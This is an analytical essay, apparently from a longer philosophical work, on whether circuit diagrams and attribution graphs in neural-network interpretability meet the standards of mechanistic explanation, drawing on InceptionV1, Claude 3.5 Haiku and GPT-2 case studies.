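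Their evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. It included neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and a neuron in a later layer that responds to cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. For the third claim they had only anecdotal evidence. To explain why it mattered, they imagined a world in which every species had cells with completely different components. Biologists there might have to study a few important species separately instead of studying cells in general.

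Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that once AI systems are complex enough, people should investigate them as they would investigate organisms. They focus on the structure that a network develops during training. This implies, though they don't put it this way, that the familiar drawing of a network as a stack of layers isn't a mechanism diagram of anything the network has learned, because the same drawing would fit the network before training, when it could do nothing useful.

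They use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to illustrate what such an investigation adds. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Many existing methods can highlight the label as the part of the image that mattered, but that doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

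### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies the mechanists' account of discovery to neural networks in more detail. Following Bechtel and his co-authors, he describes three steps. Decomposition divides a system into components and its behaviour into simpler tasks. Localization matches the tasks to the components that perform them. The third step is recomposition, as in Goldbeter's model of the fly clock.

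His best example is a later study of the curve-detecting neurons. The researchers sorted the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families by what they respond to. They then traced the weights back from the curve detectors to the input and drew a schematic in which detectors for simple edges and stripes feed detectors for lines and small curves, which feed the curve detectors. They set the weights of a blank network by hand to match the schematic, and its curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did.

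This is stronger evidence than Goldbeter's model provided for the fly clock, because the researchers took their design from the real network's weights, while Goldbeter had to choose most of his rates. Still, similar responses don't prove that two networks work the same way. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and they can't rule out that some rare second kind of image also makes the neurons respond.

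Rabiza's other example is a study by the AI company Anthropic of a small language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a long list. It produced more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who judged features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

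This is a less complete example of mechanistic explanation. The features are candidate parts, and Rabiza reports that activating them predictably changes the model's behaviour. But a list of features, like a list of the clock proteins without the feedback loop, doesn't show how one affects the next.

### Can something mathematical be a mechanism?

Rabiza considers the objection that neural networks aren't genuine mechanisms, because a mechanism has physical parts, whereas a network is a mathematical description that many kinds of computer could carry out. Computers usually run networks as operations on large tables of numbers, rarely with a separate physical component for each neuron. On a strict reading of Craver's early work, a full explanation would have to include the hardware too.

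Rabiza has two replies, both based on the work of Gualtiero Piccinini. One is that an account of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits the physical details. The other is that a network is a functional mechanism, meaning that its parts have functions and are organized so that together they compute something. Piccinini applies this idea even to a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. We can explain the machine's results by what the tape and the device do, without building one.

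The first reply uses "sketch" differently from Machamer and colleagues, for whom a sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill. Engineers know how computer chips work and leave them out on purpose, so an account of a network that omits only the chip is closer to a schema. Craver and Kaplan's view that only relevant details improve an explanation also weakens the objection. If a network gives the same answer on two chips, the difference between the chips is irrelevant to why it gives that answer. Rabiza makes an exception for speed, since the hardware does matter if someone asks why a language model is too slow on a phone.

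In a footnote, he assumes that neurons are abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, and that their activities bottom out in physical events. This is hard to reconcile with his point about how computers run networks, since the same circuits on a chip may do the calculations for one neuron after another. It seems better to say that explanations in interpretability research bottom out at arithmetic. Researchers accept multiplication and addition without further explanation, as molecular biologists accept the bonding of molecules.

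Rabiza also lists error minimization and backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust the weights, among the activities of a network's components. These belong to the mechanism that trains the network, so a diagram of how a trained network recognizes a curve should leave them out.

### Neurons, attention heads and features

A survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), *Unboxing the Black Box*, allows researchers to treat any component that takes part in producing the output as a part of a mechanism. That leaves several candidates:

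| Candidate part | What it does | Where the explanation bottoms out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Responds when its weighted inputs add up to enough | Multiplication, addition and a fixed rule | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | Carries information from one position in a text to another | Arithmetic that sets how much each position contributes, and what | May not have a single job |
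| Learned feature | Becomes active when the input has some property, and affects later features | A combination of neurons' activity, and then the same arithmetic | Depends on the method that researchers use to find it |

Neurons are the obvious parts to draw because they correspond to definite places in the network, but a neuron that responds to several unrelated things makes a circuit hard to draw. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found that it isn't detecting something cats and cars have in common. They explain that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

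Attention heads are easier to describe by their activities, because a reader can picture them moving information. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) lists them, along with neurons, among the components that often don't match a meaningful function. If a head copies names in one text and does something else in another, a box labelled "copies names" is correct only for some inputs.

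Features usually have clearer functions. A feature is a pattern across many neurons and has no place of its own, so it may seem odd to call it a part, but Kästner and Crook accept such patterns as components, provided they serve a function in the system. Researchers can also intervene on a feature by changing the activity of all its neurons together, as Craver's test for parts requires.

Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" in two senses. It can mean either a pattern inside the network, which philosophers call the vehicle of a representation, or the property that the pattern stands for, which they call the content. In a circuit diagram, a box marked "Texas" stands for a vehicle, and the word "Texas" gives its content. Researchers could therefore draw every arrow correctly and still mislabel a box. If the "Texas" pattern responded to any southern state, the arrows would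 still show correctly what it affects, but a reader would misunderstand why the network gave its answer.

### Is there one correct way to divide a network?

Sparse autoencoders raise this question because the features they find depend on how many a researcher allows them to learn. An autoencoder with a small number of features might learn one for Texas, while one with more might replace it with separate features for Texan cities, Texan politics and so on. Researchers call this feature splitting, and many regard it as a problem because they don't know which set of features is the real one.

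Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct set. They criticize the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which they find in other researchers' talk of "ground truth" features and of carving networks at their joints. They note that biological mechanisms are nested too, and that no level is more real than the others. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best choice may depend on whether researchers want to control a model's outputs or detect deception.

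This fits the answer to Franklin-Hall's problem of how to divide a nerve cell, which was that people had to choose their questions before they could choose the parts. It also makes feature splitting less worrying, because a coarse diagram with one "Texas" feature and a fine diagram with several can both be accurate.

But some decompositions contradict each other. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two groups that studied the same mathematical task and seemed to produce two valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that could not both be right. Having different purposes can't reconcile explanations like these. A second toy network makes the problem easier to see:

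first unit = a − b, or 0 if that is negative

second unit = b − a, or 0 if that is negative

output = first unit + second unit

Like the earlier network, this one outputs 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. But each of its units responds when one particular input is on without the other, and neither unit counts anything. Someone could use a diagram of this network to predict every output of the earlier one, but the diagram would be wrong about how the earlier network works.

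We can tell the two networks apart by intervening on them. Disabling the second unit of the counting network changes its output from 0 to 2 when both inputs are on. If we disable the second unit of the other network, that network stops responding when only b is on.

Unusual inputs can also help tell the two networks apart. If a and b are both 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. This example supports the view of Williams and colleagues that interpretability researchers have underused purely behavioural experiments, such as mapping what a model does in odd cases and how it breaks down. Different mechanisms can produce different behaviour, so it is a mistake to treat the study of behaviour as separate from the study of mechanisms.

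### Four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four requirements for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside:

- It must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network and not the larger software system around it. A chatbot, for example, also has a procedure for choosing each word from the network's probabilities, and it may have access to a search engine.
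- It must be ontic, meaning that its parts are real. They give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This describes a series of causes, but one of them doesn't exist.
- It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood doesn't do this, and neither does saying that a metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated.
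- It must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

Their "ontic" requirement, that an explanation must refer to real things, is weaker than Craver's ontic view. Bechtel and Abrahamsen could accept it while still holding that explanations are representations. The requirement that an explanation have no gaps is much more demanding. Taken literally, it would exclude any circuit diagram with an unexplained step, so most researchers will probably have to treat it as a goal.

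The model-level requirement limits what these explanations can cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that explaining one network may not be enough to explain what a system does if the system runs the network repeatedly, gives it tools or combines it with other networks.

They also call an explanation behaviourally faithful to a model if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activity at each layer of the model. As an explanation of the counting network, the second toy network is behaviourally faithful on the four ordinary inputs but not explanatorily faithful. When both inputs are on, the counting network's units have the values 2 and 1, while the other network's are both 0.

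### Choosing between explanations

Several explanations might meet all four requirements, so the companion paper lists properties that give researchers reason to prefer one to another. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. One that is especially useful for diagrams comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with a score:

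score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data, and complexity might be its length. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. Suppose we measure both terms in bits, and an arrow in a diagram adds 2 bits of accuracy but takes 5 bits to describe. Removing the arrow would raise the score by 3 bits, so the diagram is easy to vary. If the arrow added 8 bits of accuracy instead, removing it would lower the score by 3 bits.

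The score depends on the measure of complexity used, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers haven't settled on one. The score also treats accuracy as a single quantity. The earlier rule, that an omission matters if what is left out could change the outcome in question, is less precise but takes more account of what a reader wants explained.

In another method they discuss, which returns to the problem of the complete record, researchers turn an explanation into a proof that a model performs at least to a certain standard. Anyone can prove this by running the model on every input, but that takes a very long time. If an explanation has identified real structure, it should allow a shorter proof without weakening the guarantee too much. Nobody yet knows how to make this work for much larger models.

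Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits well for describing causes but poorly for unification, because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time and pay little attention to parts that several circuits share. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. The comparison seems fair for lists of features but less fair for circuit diagrams, which at least show interactions.

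### Are features artefacts of the method?

A sparse autoencoder always produces a list of features, so the list is not evidence that the network uses them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that the method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that the network's activity is a sum of them. A network that worked differently would still yield a list, and some of its features might look meaningful. According to the companion paper, some features that help an autoencoder reproduce a layer's activity also have little effect on what the network does next. A researcher could add or remove such features almost at will.

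The best response is to test features one by one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activity represents something. Applied to a supposed "Texas" feature, they would be:

- Information: the pattern is active when the text concerns Texas, so someone could use it to predict whether it does.
- Use: removing that information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
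- Misrepresentation: putting the pattern into the model while it processes a text about another state makes the model more likely to treat the text as being about Texas.

An artefact might pass the first test, because a pattern can correlate with Texas without affecting anything, but it is much less likely to pass the other two. Bogen and Woodward's advice about phenomena also applies, since a feature that several independent methods detect is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for their curve detectors, including some based on natural images, artificial images, and how later neurons use the detectors.

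Ayonrinde and Jaburi also offer a general argument for believing in features, based on the no-miracles argument for scientific realism. They argue that networks' accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to real structure in the world. Likewise, an explanation that successfully predicts the activity at each layer is probably close to the truth. This gives some reason to expect structure inside a successful network, but less reason to accept their further conclusion that a model has a unique ideal explanation, because two sets of features might predict the same activity equally well.

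### When the work is spread out

Researchers who decompose a system assume that its parts perform simpler tasks that together produce its behaviour. Many neural networks spread each task over a large number of neurons. Rabiza quotes the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who doubts that a map of components helps when they are "tiny, simple, and numerous". He replies that researchers can use larger units, such as circuits and patterns of activity.

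Olah and colleagues found an example of such spreading in InceptionV1. After the neuron that detects cars, the network distributes its information about cars over several neurons in the next layer, most of which seem mainly to detect dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. A simplified, invented case with two neurons and three features shows how that is possible:

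| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Car score | Dog score | Boat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Car and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The car score is the activity of neuron 1. The dog score is −0.5 times neuron 1 plus 0.87 times neuron 2, and the boat score is −0.5 times neuron 1 minus 0.87 times neuron 2. If a later layer discards negative scores, the remaining score identifies the object present, even though neither neuron stands for a single object. When a car and a dog appear together, their scores are half as high as when each appears alone, so the system works best if they rarely appear together.

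A diagram of this network with a box for each neuron would be hard to interpret, but one with a box for each feature would be simple. So a network that spreads its processing over many neurons may still have parts, and neurons may just be the wrong parts to draw.

This reply has limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorized some answers or may rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts. For a memorized answer, there may be no explanation much shorter than the record of the arithmetic. A network might also use what they call alien concepts, which people can't grasp at all. They say the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand what matters in a network, and they offer no argument for it. Researchers will have to find out separately for each behaviour whether a manageable set of parts produces it.

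### An arrow with a number on it

These philosophers say very little about diagrams. Kästner and Crook mention in a parenthesis that explanations of whole systems usually involve diagrams. Rabiza says that diagrams of mechanisms often show activities as labelled arrows, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that a directed graph (points joined by arrows) can represent a mechanism. None of them asks what an arrow in a drawing of a neural network has to show, so what follows is an inference from their work.

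In many circuit diagrams, an arrow from one part to another carries a number. When the number is a weight, the first part excites the second if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Machamer and colleagues warned that words such as "inhibit" can hide that nobody knows what happens. A number is more precise than a word, but it gives only the direction and strength of an effect.

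This objection is weaker for an arrow between two neurons in neighbouring layers than it would be in biology, where the underlying chemistry may be undiscovered. We know exactly what happens along the arrow, because the computer multiplies the first neuron's activation by the weight and adds the result to the second neuron's total. But every such arrow stands for the same activity, so a reader learns nothing about a particular network when the activity is named.

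People can identify the informative activities when they consider several weights together and know what the parts represent. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same research, Olah (2020) said that people can understand weights only if they understand the neurons the weights connect. In the counting network, the weight −2 means little by itself. Once we know that the first unit counts the inputs and the second detects that both are on, we can see that the −2 cancels the count.

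The curve detectors are a real example. The connection from an early curve detector to a later one consists of 25 weights, one for each position in a small square. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later neuron therefore responds most strongly when the early detector responds to pieces of curve all along the same arc. A diagram that replaced the 25 weights with one arrow labelled "+" would show the effect correctly but leave out how the network recognizes a longer curve.

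An arrow between features several layers apart leaves out more, because its number may combine the effects of many routes through the network. Two such arrows could both be labeled 0.4 even though one stands for an attention head copying a name and the other for a feature suppressing a rival answer. To tell them apart, a reader has to look at the steps each arrow replaces.

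## Neural network circuit diagrams put to the test

Researchers at Anthropic have drawn many diagrams with numbered arrows between features, and the philosophy of mechanisms offers a way to judge them. Philosophers of biology have not written a checklist for such diagrams. The seven tests below and the resulting verdicts on neural networks are inferences from those philosophers' work.

1. The diagram names the phenomenon it explains and the range of cases it covers.
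2. Its symbols stand for working parts.
3. Each arrow stands for an activity that someone can state.
4. It marks its gaps.
5. Running it, in the head or on a computer, yields the phenomenon.
6. Nothing it leaves out could change the outcome within the stated range.
7. Interventions support it against rival diagrams.

A diagram can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, Watson's drawing of holes in RNA was easy to run, but evidence from real cells counted against it.

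### How to make an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on that one prompt, to find out whether the model had identified the state as Texas or had just memorized the answer to a similar sentence.

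Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first replace the parts of the model that are hardest to interpret, the blocks of ordinary units. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce those blocks' outputs using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For Haiku, the list had 30 million features, and about 235 were active on an average token (a word or a piece of one). The model with these features in place of its blocks is called the "replacement model".

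The replacement reproduces the original model imperfectly. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, researchers therefore measure the difference between the original blocks' output and the features' output, and add it back as "error nodes". These nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can interpret them.

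The researchers also record the original model's attention patterns, which set how much information each position in the text takes from each earlier one, and hold them fixed. The graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

Holding these patterns fixed gives the arrows a simple meaning:

arrow = activity of the first feature × weight between the two features

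The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total is above its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin". The arrow between them has a value of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If a "say a capital" feature adds 0.5 and an error node subtracts 0.1, the total is 1.0. If the threshold is 0.8, the "Austin" feature becomes active. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 0.4, which is too low to activate it.

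An arrow describes the first feature's contribution to the second on one prompt, because the calculation includes the first feature's activity. On another prompt, the arrow between the same two features may be different or absent.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes and arrows that have the least influence on the answer. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. Researchers then manually label each feature, based on texts that activate it, and group features that play a similar role on this prompt into one box.

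### Swapping Texas for California

In simplified form, the result for the Dallas prompt is:

```
Dallas  →  Texas          ↘
                            say Austin  →  "Austin"
capital →  say a capital  ↗
```

There are also direct arrows to the answer from the "Texas" and "say a capital" boxes, and from "Dallas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They suppressed one box at a time by forcing its features to negative values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

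They then made a second graph, for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same layout, with California where Texas had been and Sacramento where Austin had been. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is hard to explain if the model had only memorized a sentence about Dallas, since California appears nowhere in the prompt. But the direct arrow from "Dallas" suggests that the model also uses a shortcut, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it uses both routes in parallel.

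### What the Dallas graph explains

The graph explains an unusually precise phenomenon, the model's one answer to one prompt. The suppression experiments also show which contrast each part of the graph explains. The "Texas" part helps explain why the model said Austin instead of Sacramento, and the "say a capital" part helps explain why it said Austin instead of something that isn't a capital.

The drawing's range is its weaker point, because the graph covers a single sentence and a reader will naturally take the drawing as an account of how Haiku finds state capitals. The Oakland graph and the swap support that broader claim for at least one other state. When the researchers activated features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer, so the circuit may work better for states than for other places.

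The swap is good evidence that the features in the "Texas" box, taken as a group, are a working part of the model. Individual features can have little to do with the prompt. One, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box marked "say during" would therefore contain different features on different prompts.

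Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for features involved in addition, because they could try every pair of two-digit numbers. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect labelling to be even harder for vaguer subjects, such as refusing a request.

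### Arrows that skip the interesting part

The Dallas graph does worst on activities. Its arrows don't show, for instance, which attention heads carried the information.

For some prompts, this omission removes the whole explanation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and Haiku predicts "Sally". An attention head probably attends to what followed "Aunt" last time, as in the two-head circuit that completes repeated sequences. But the attribution graph only has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. Similarly, when Haiku picks 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the letter B in its answer to the option marked B, but leaves out how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

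They suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. This is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 235 active features at each position, there could be about 55,000 pairs for every two positions.

### Gaps with a size

Error nodes improve on the question marks in biologists' diagrams because they mark gaps even if nobody has noticed them. The software calculates how much the features failed to reproduce, whatever the reason. In one case, a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capitals, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Readers could therefore easily see that the graph did not explain where the model's refusal came from.

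The graph doesn't mark other gaps, including the missing account of attention and the inactive features it omits by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. If the model invents an answer, part of the explanation may be that something suppressed a "can't answer" feature, but a graph of active features doesn't show this. The simplified drawing shows even less, because it includes only some of the features and leaves out how much the error nodes contribute.

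### Does the graph produce "Austin"?

A reader can easily follow the diagram from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas plus "capital" to Austin, but the reader already knows that Austin is the capital of Texas. If the boxes had numbers instead of names, the same arrows would lead from box 1 to box 4, and no reader would find that informative. The labels let readers fill in the step that the network somehow has to perform, getting from Texas to Austin rather than to Houston.

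A computer can run the full graph with no separate knowledge of geography and get the right answer, "Austin". This is weaker evidence for the features than it seems, because the error nodes add back whatever the features got wrong. Even a poor set of features would therefore give the same answer.

A more informative test is to change something in the model and see whether the graph predicts the effect. Ameisen and colleagues report that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. When they compared whole patterns of activity, the replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew quickly over later layers.

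Their addition example includes one result that fits the explanation and one that doesn't. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate routes. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which fits the idea that it now added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit from the other route. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

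### What pruning removes

Pruning makes a graph readable at a price that researchers can measure. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the remaining features account for. For one prompt about an acronym, they report:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
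| 27 | 0.58 |

So a graph with 27 nodes, which a person might take in at a glance, leaves about two-fifths of that input unexplained.

The score doesn't cover the last step, in which people choose a handful of boxes to draw. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour those boxes account for, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as ones that register that a prompt is about mathematics. Omitting these is reasonable if the question is why the model gave one number and not another, but readers have no evidence that everything else was safe to omit. In the Dallas case, the simplified account leaves out a feature that makes the model less likely to say "Austin" specifically when that is the likely answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspect, but aren't sure, that it regulates the model's confidence.

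### How much the interventions prove

The swap is the best evidence for the Dallas graph, because it favours the two-step account over a specific rival. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before seeing the results, so they couldn't adjust the boxes to fit.

Some of the supporting results are weaker. The researchers apply each change up to a chosen layer, and the method guarantees that any effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph. They also usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the guaranteed agreement and put most weight on changes in the model's answer, which the method does not guarantee.

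They also report that the method gave satisfying results for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, a figure based on their own judgement and not on a measurement of accuracy. The cases they published come from among these successes, and even in those, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that if someone used the method to look for dangerous reasoning in a model and found none, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

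Other researchers can now check circuit diagrams themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for models with public weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs.

### The circuit that picks the right name

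An older diagram does better on some of the same tests. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a model tiny by today's standards. It can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main ones work in three stages:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on where.
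- S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the next group of heads from attending to "John". (The S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Four of the seven tests are quick to apply:

| Test | How the name circuit does |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon and range | Well. It explains why the model prefers one name to the other, in sentences built from 15 templates |
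| Working parts | Well for the name movers. In over 95% of trials, the name they attended to came out among the five likeliest words, against under 20% for an average head. The heads that detect repeats had fewer checks |
| Activities | Better than the Dallas graph. Arrows stand for copying a name, signalling a position or suppressing attention, though nobody knows how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend |
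| Gaps | Partly. The circuit has only attention heads, but the model fails the task without the blocks of ordinary units after the first layer. The text admits this |

Wang and colleagues proposed three measures relevant to the remaining tests. All three use the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 in the full model.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task alone. The researchers "knocked out" every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output on similar sentences with three different names. The gap fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original size.

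A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for the same task, either of which is enough. A diagram of just one would be perfectly faithful, but it would wrongly predict that the model fails when that circuit is disabled. To catch this, the researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compare the results. Random removals revealed no problem, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original gap.

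Minimality asks whether every head is needed. Each head made a difference of at least 1% in some condition.

The model had backups, much as mammals have two versions of CRY. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers at once, performance dropped by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the diagram. They also found that a simpler circuit without the backups was about as faithful as the full one, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a diagram is complete.

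The diagram did help the researchers predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, Mary, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

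### A score that depends on how researchers remove things

The 87% has not proved to be a reliable measure of the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small, reasonable changes in method. They varied whether to knock out whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether to replace a head's output with an average or with its output on one other sentence. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

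The circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Adding the gaps first gives 4 out of 4.5, or 89%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores, and that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

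This is partly a dispute about which phenomenon the circuit explains. If researchers set the other heads to zero, they also delete the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. If they instead use an average over sentences where the next word should be a name, that information survives, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task and the method of removal cannot be separated. In the philosophers' terms, a circuit that explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" may not explain why it predicts "Mary" rather than "the". Wang and colleagues could have answered this objection by stating the contrast next to their diagram.

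The range of inputs a circuit explains is also uncertain. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), few studies have tested a circuit on prompts outside the format used to find it, and those tests were often limited. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran such a test on the name circuit in 2024 and found that it can fail systematically on some quite ordinary inputs.

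### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even if a circuit passes every measure its authors use, rival circuits could pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such rivals in networks small enough to check completely in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the same task as the counting network in the earlier toy example.

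They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logical operation, such as "at least one input is on", and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

A small invented network shows how one set of numbers can be interpreted in two ways. Its first unit adds the inputs a and b, and its second computes a + b − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative. Its output is 3 times the first unit minus 4 times the second.

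| Inputs that are on | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One reading is that the first unit detects "at least one" (any value above 0.5) and the second detects "both" (any value above 1). Another is that the first detects "both" (above 1.5) and the second "at least one" (above 0.25). Each reading fits the table, because in either case the output is on when "at least one" is true and "both" is false.

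An intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we turn on one input but force the first unit up to 2. If the first reading is right, nothing has changed and the output should stay on. If the second is right, the first unit now signals "both", so the output should go off. The output is 6 − 2 = 4, which is on, so the second reading is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues also found support for more than one explanation when they used interventions. They took two step-by-step procedures for the task and looked for places in the network where each might be carried out. They tested each place by copying internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then checking whether the output changed as expected under the procedure. They found 159 places with perfect scores, including some for each procedure.

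The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as each hidden layer grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced that number.

### Possible circuits and actual ones

These results fit the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually accounts, though Méloux and colleagues don't use those terms. Running a circuit with everything else removed shows that it could do the task, but not that it does so when the rest of the network is running. So a perfect faithfulness score supports only a how-possibly account, just as Goldbeter's model showed that a feedback loop could keep time.

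Some of the 85 circuits may be compatible, however. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same procedure and differ only in where the network carries it out. But a network may do the same thing in two places, and an accurate diagram would then show both. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads for moving names. The harder cases are explanations that describe different procedures but pass the same intervention tests. Researchers shouldn't present a diagram as how the network works if they can't rule out such alternatives.

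One response is to stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. Williams and colleagues would probably agree, but this works only while the competing explanations make the same predictions. Another response is to require an explanation to account for the network's whole state and to justify each omission by showing that it has no effect. This requirement is close to the test for omissions and far more demanding than checking whether a circuit gives the right output. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single out one explanation, since several were equally simple in these experiments.

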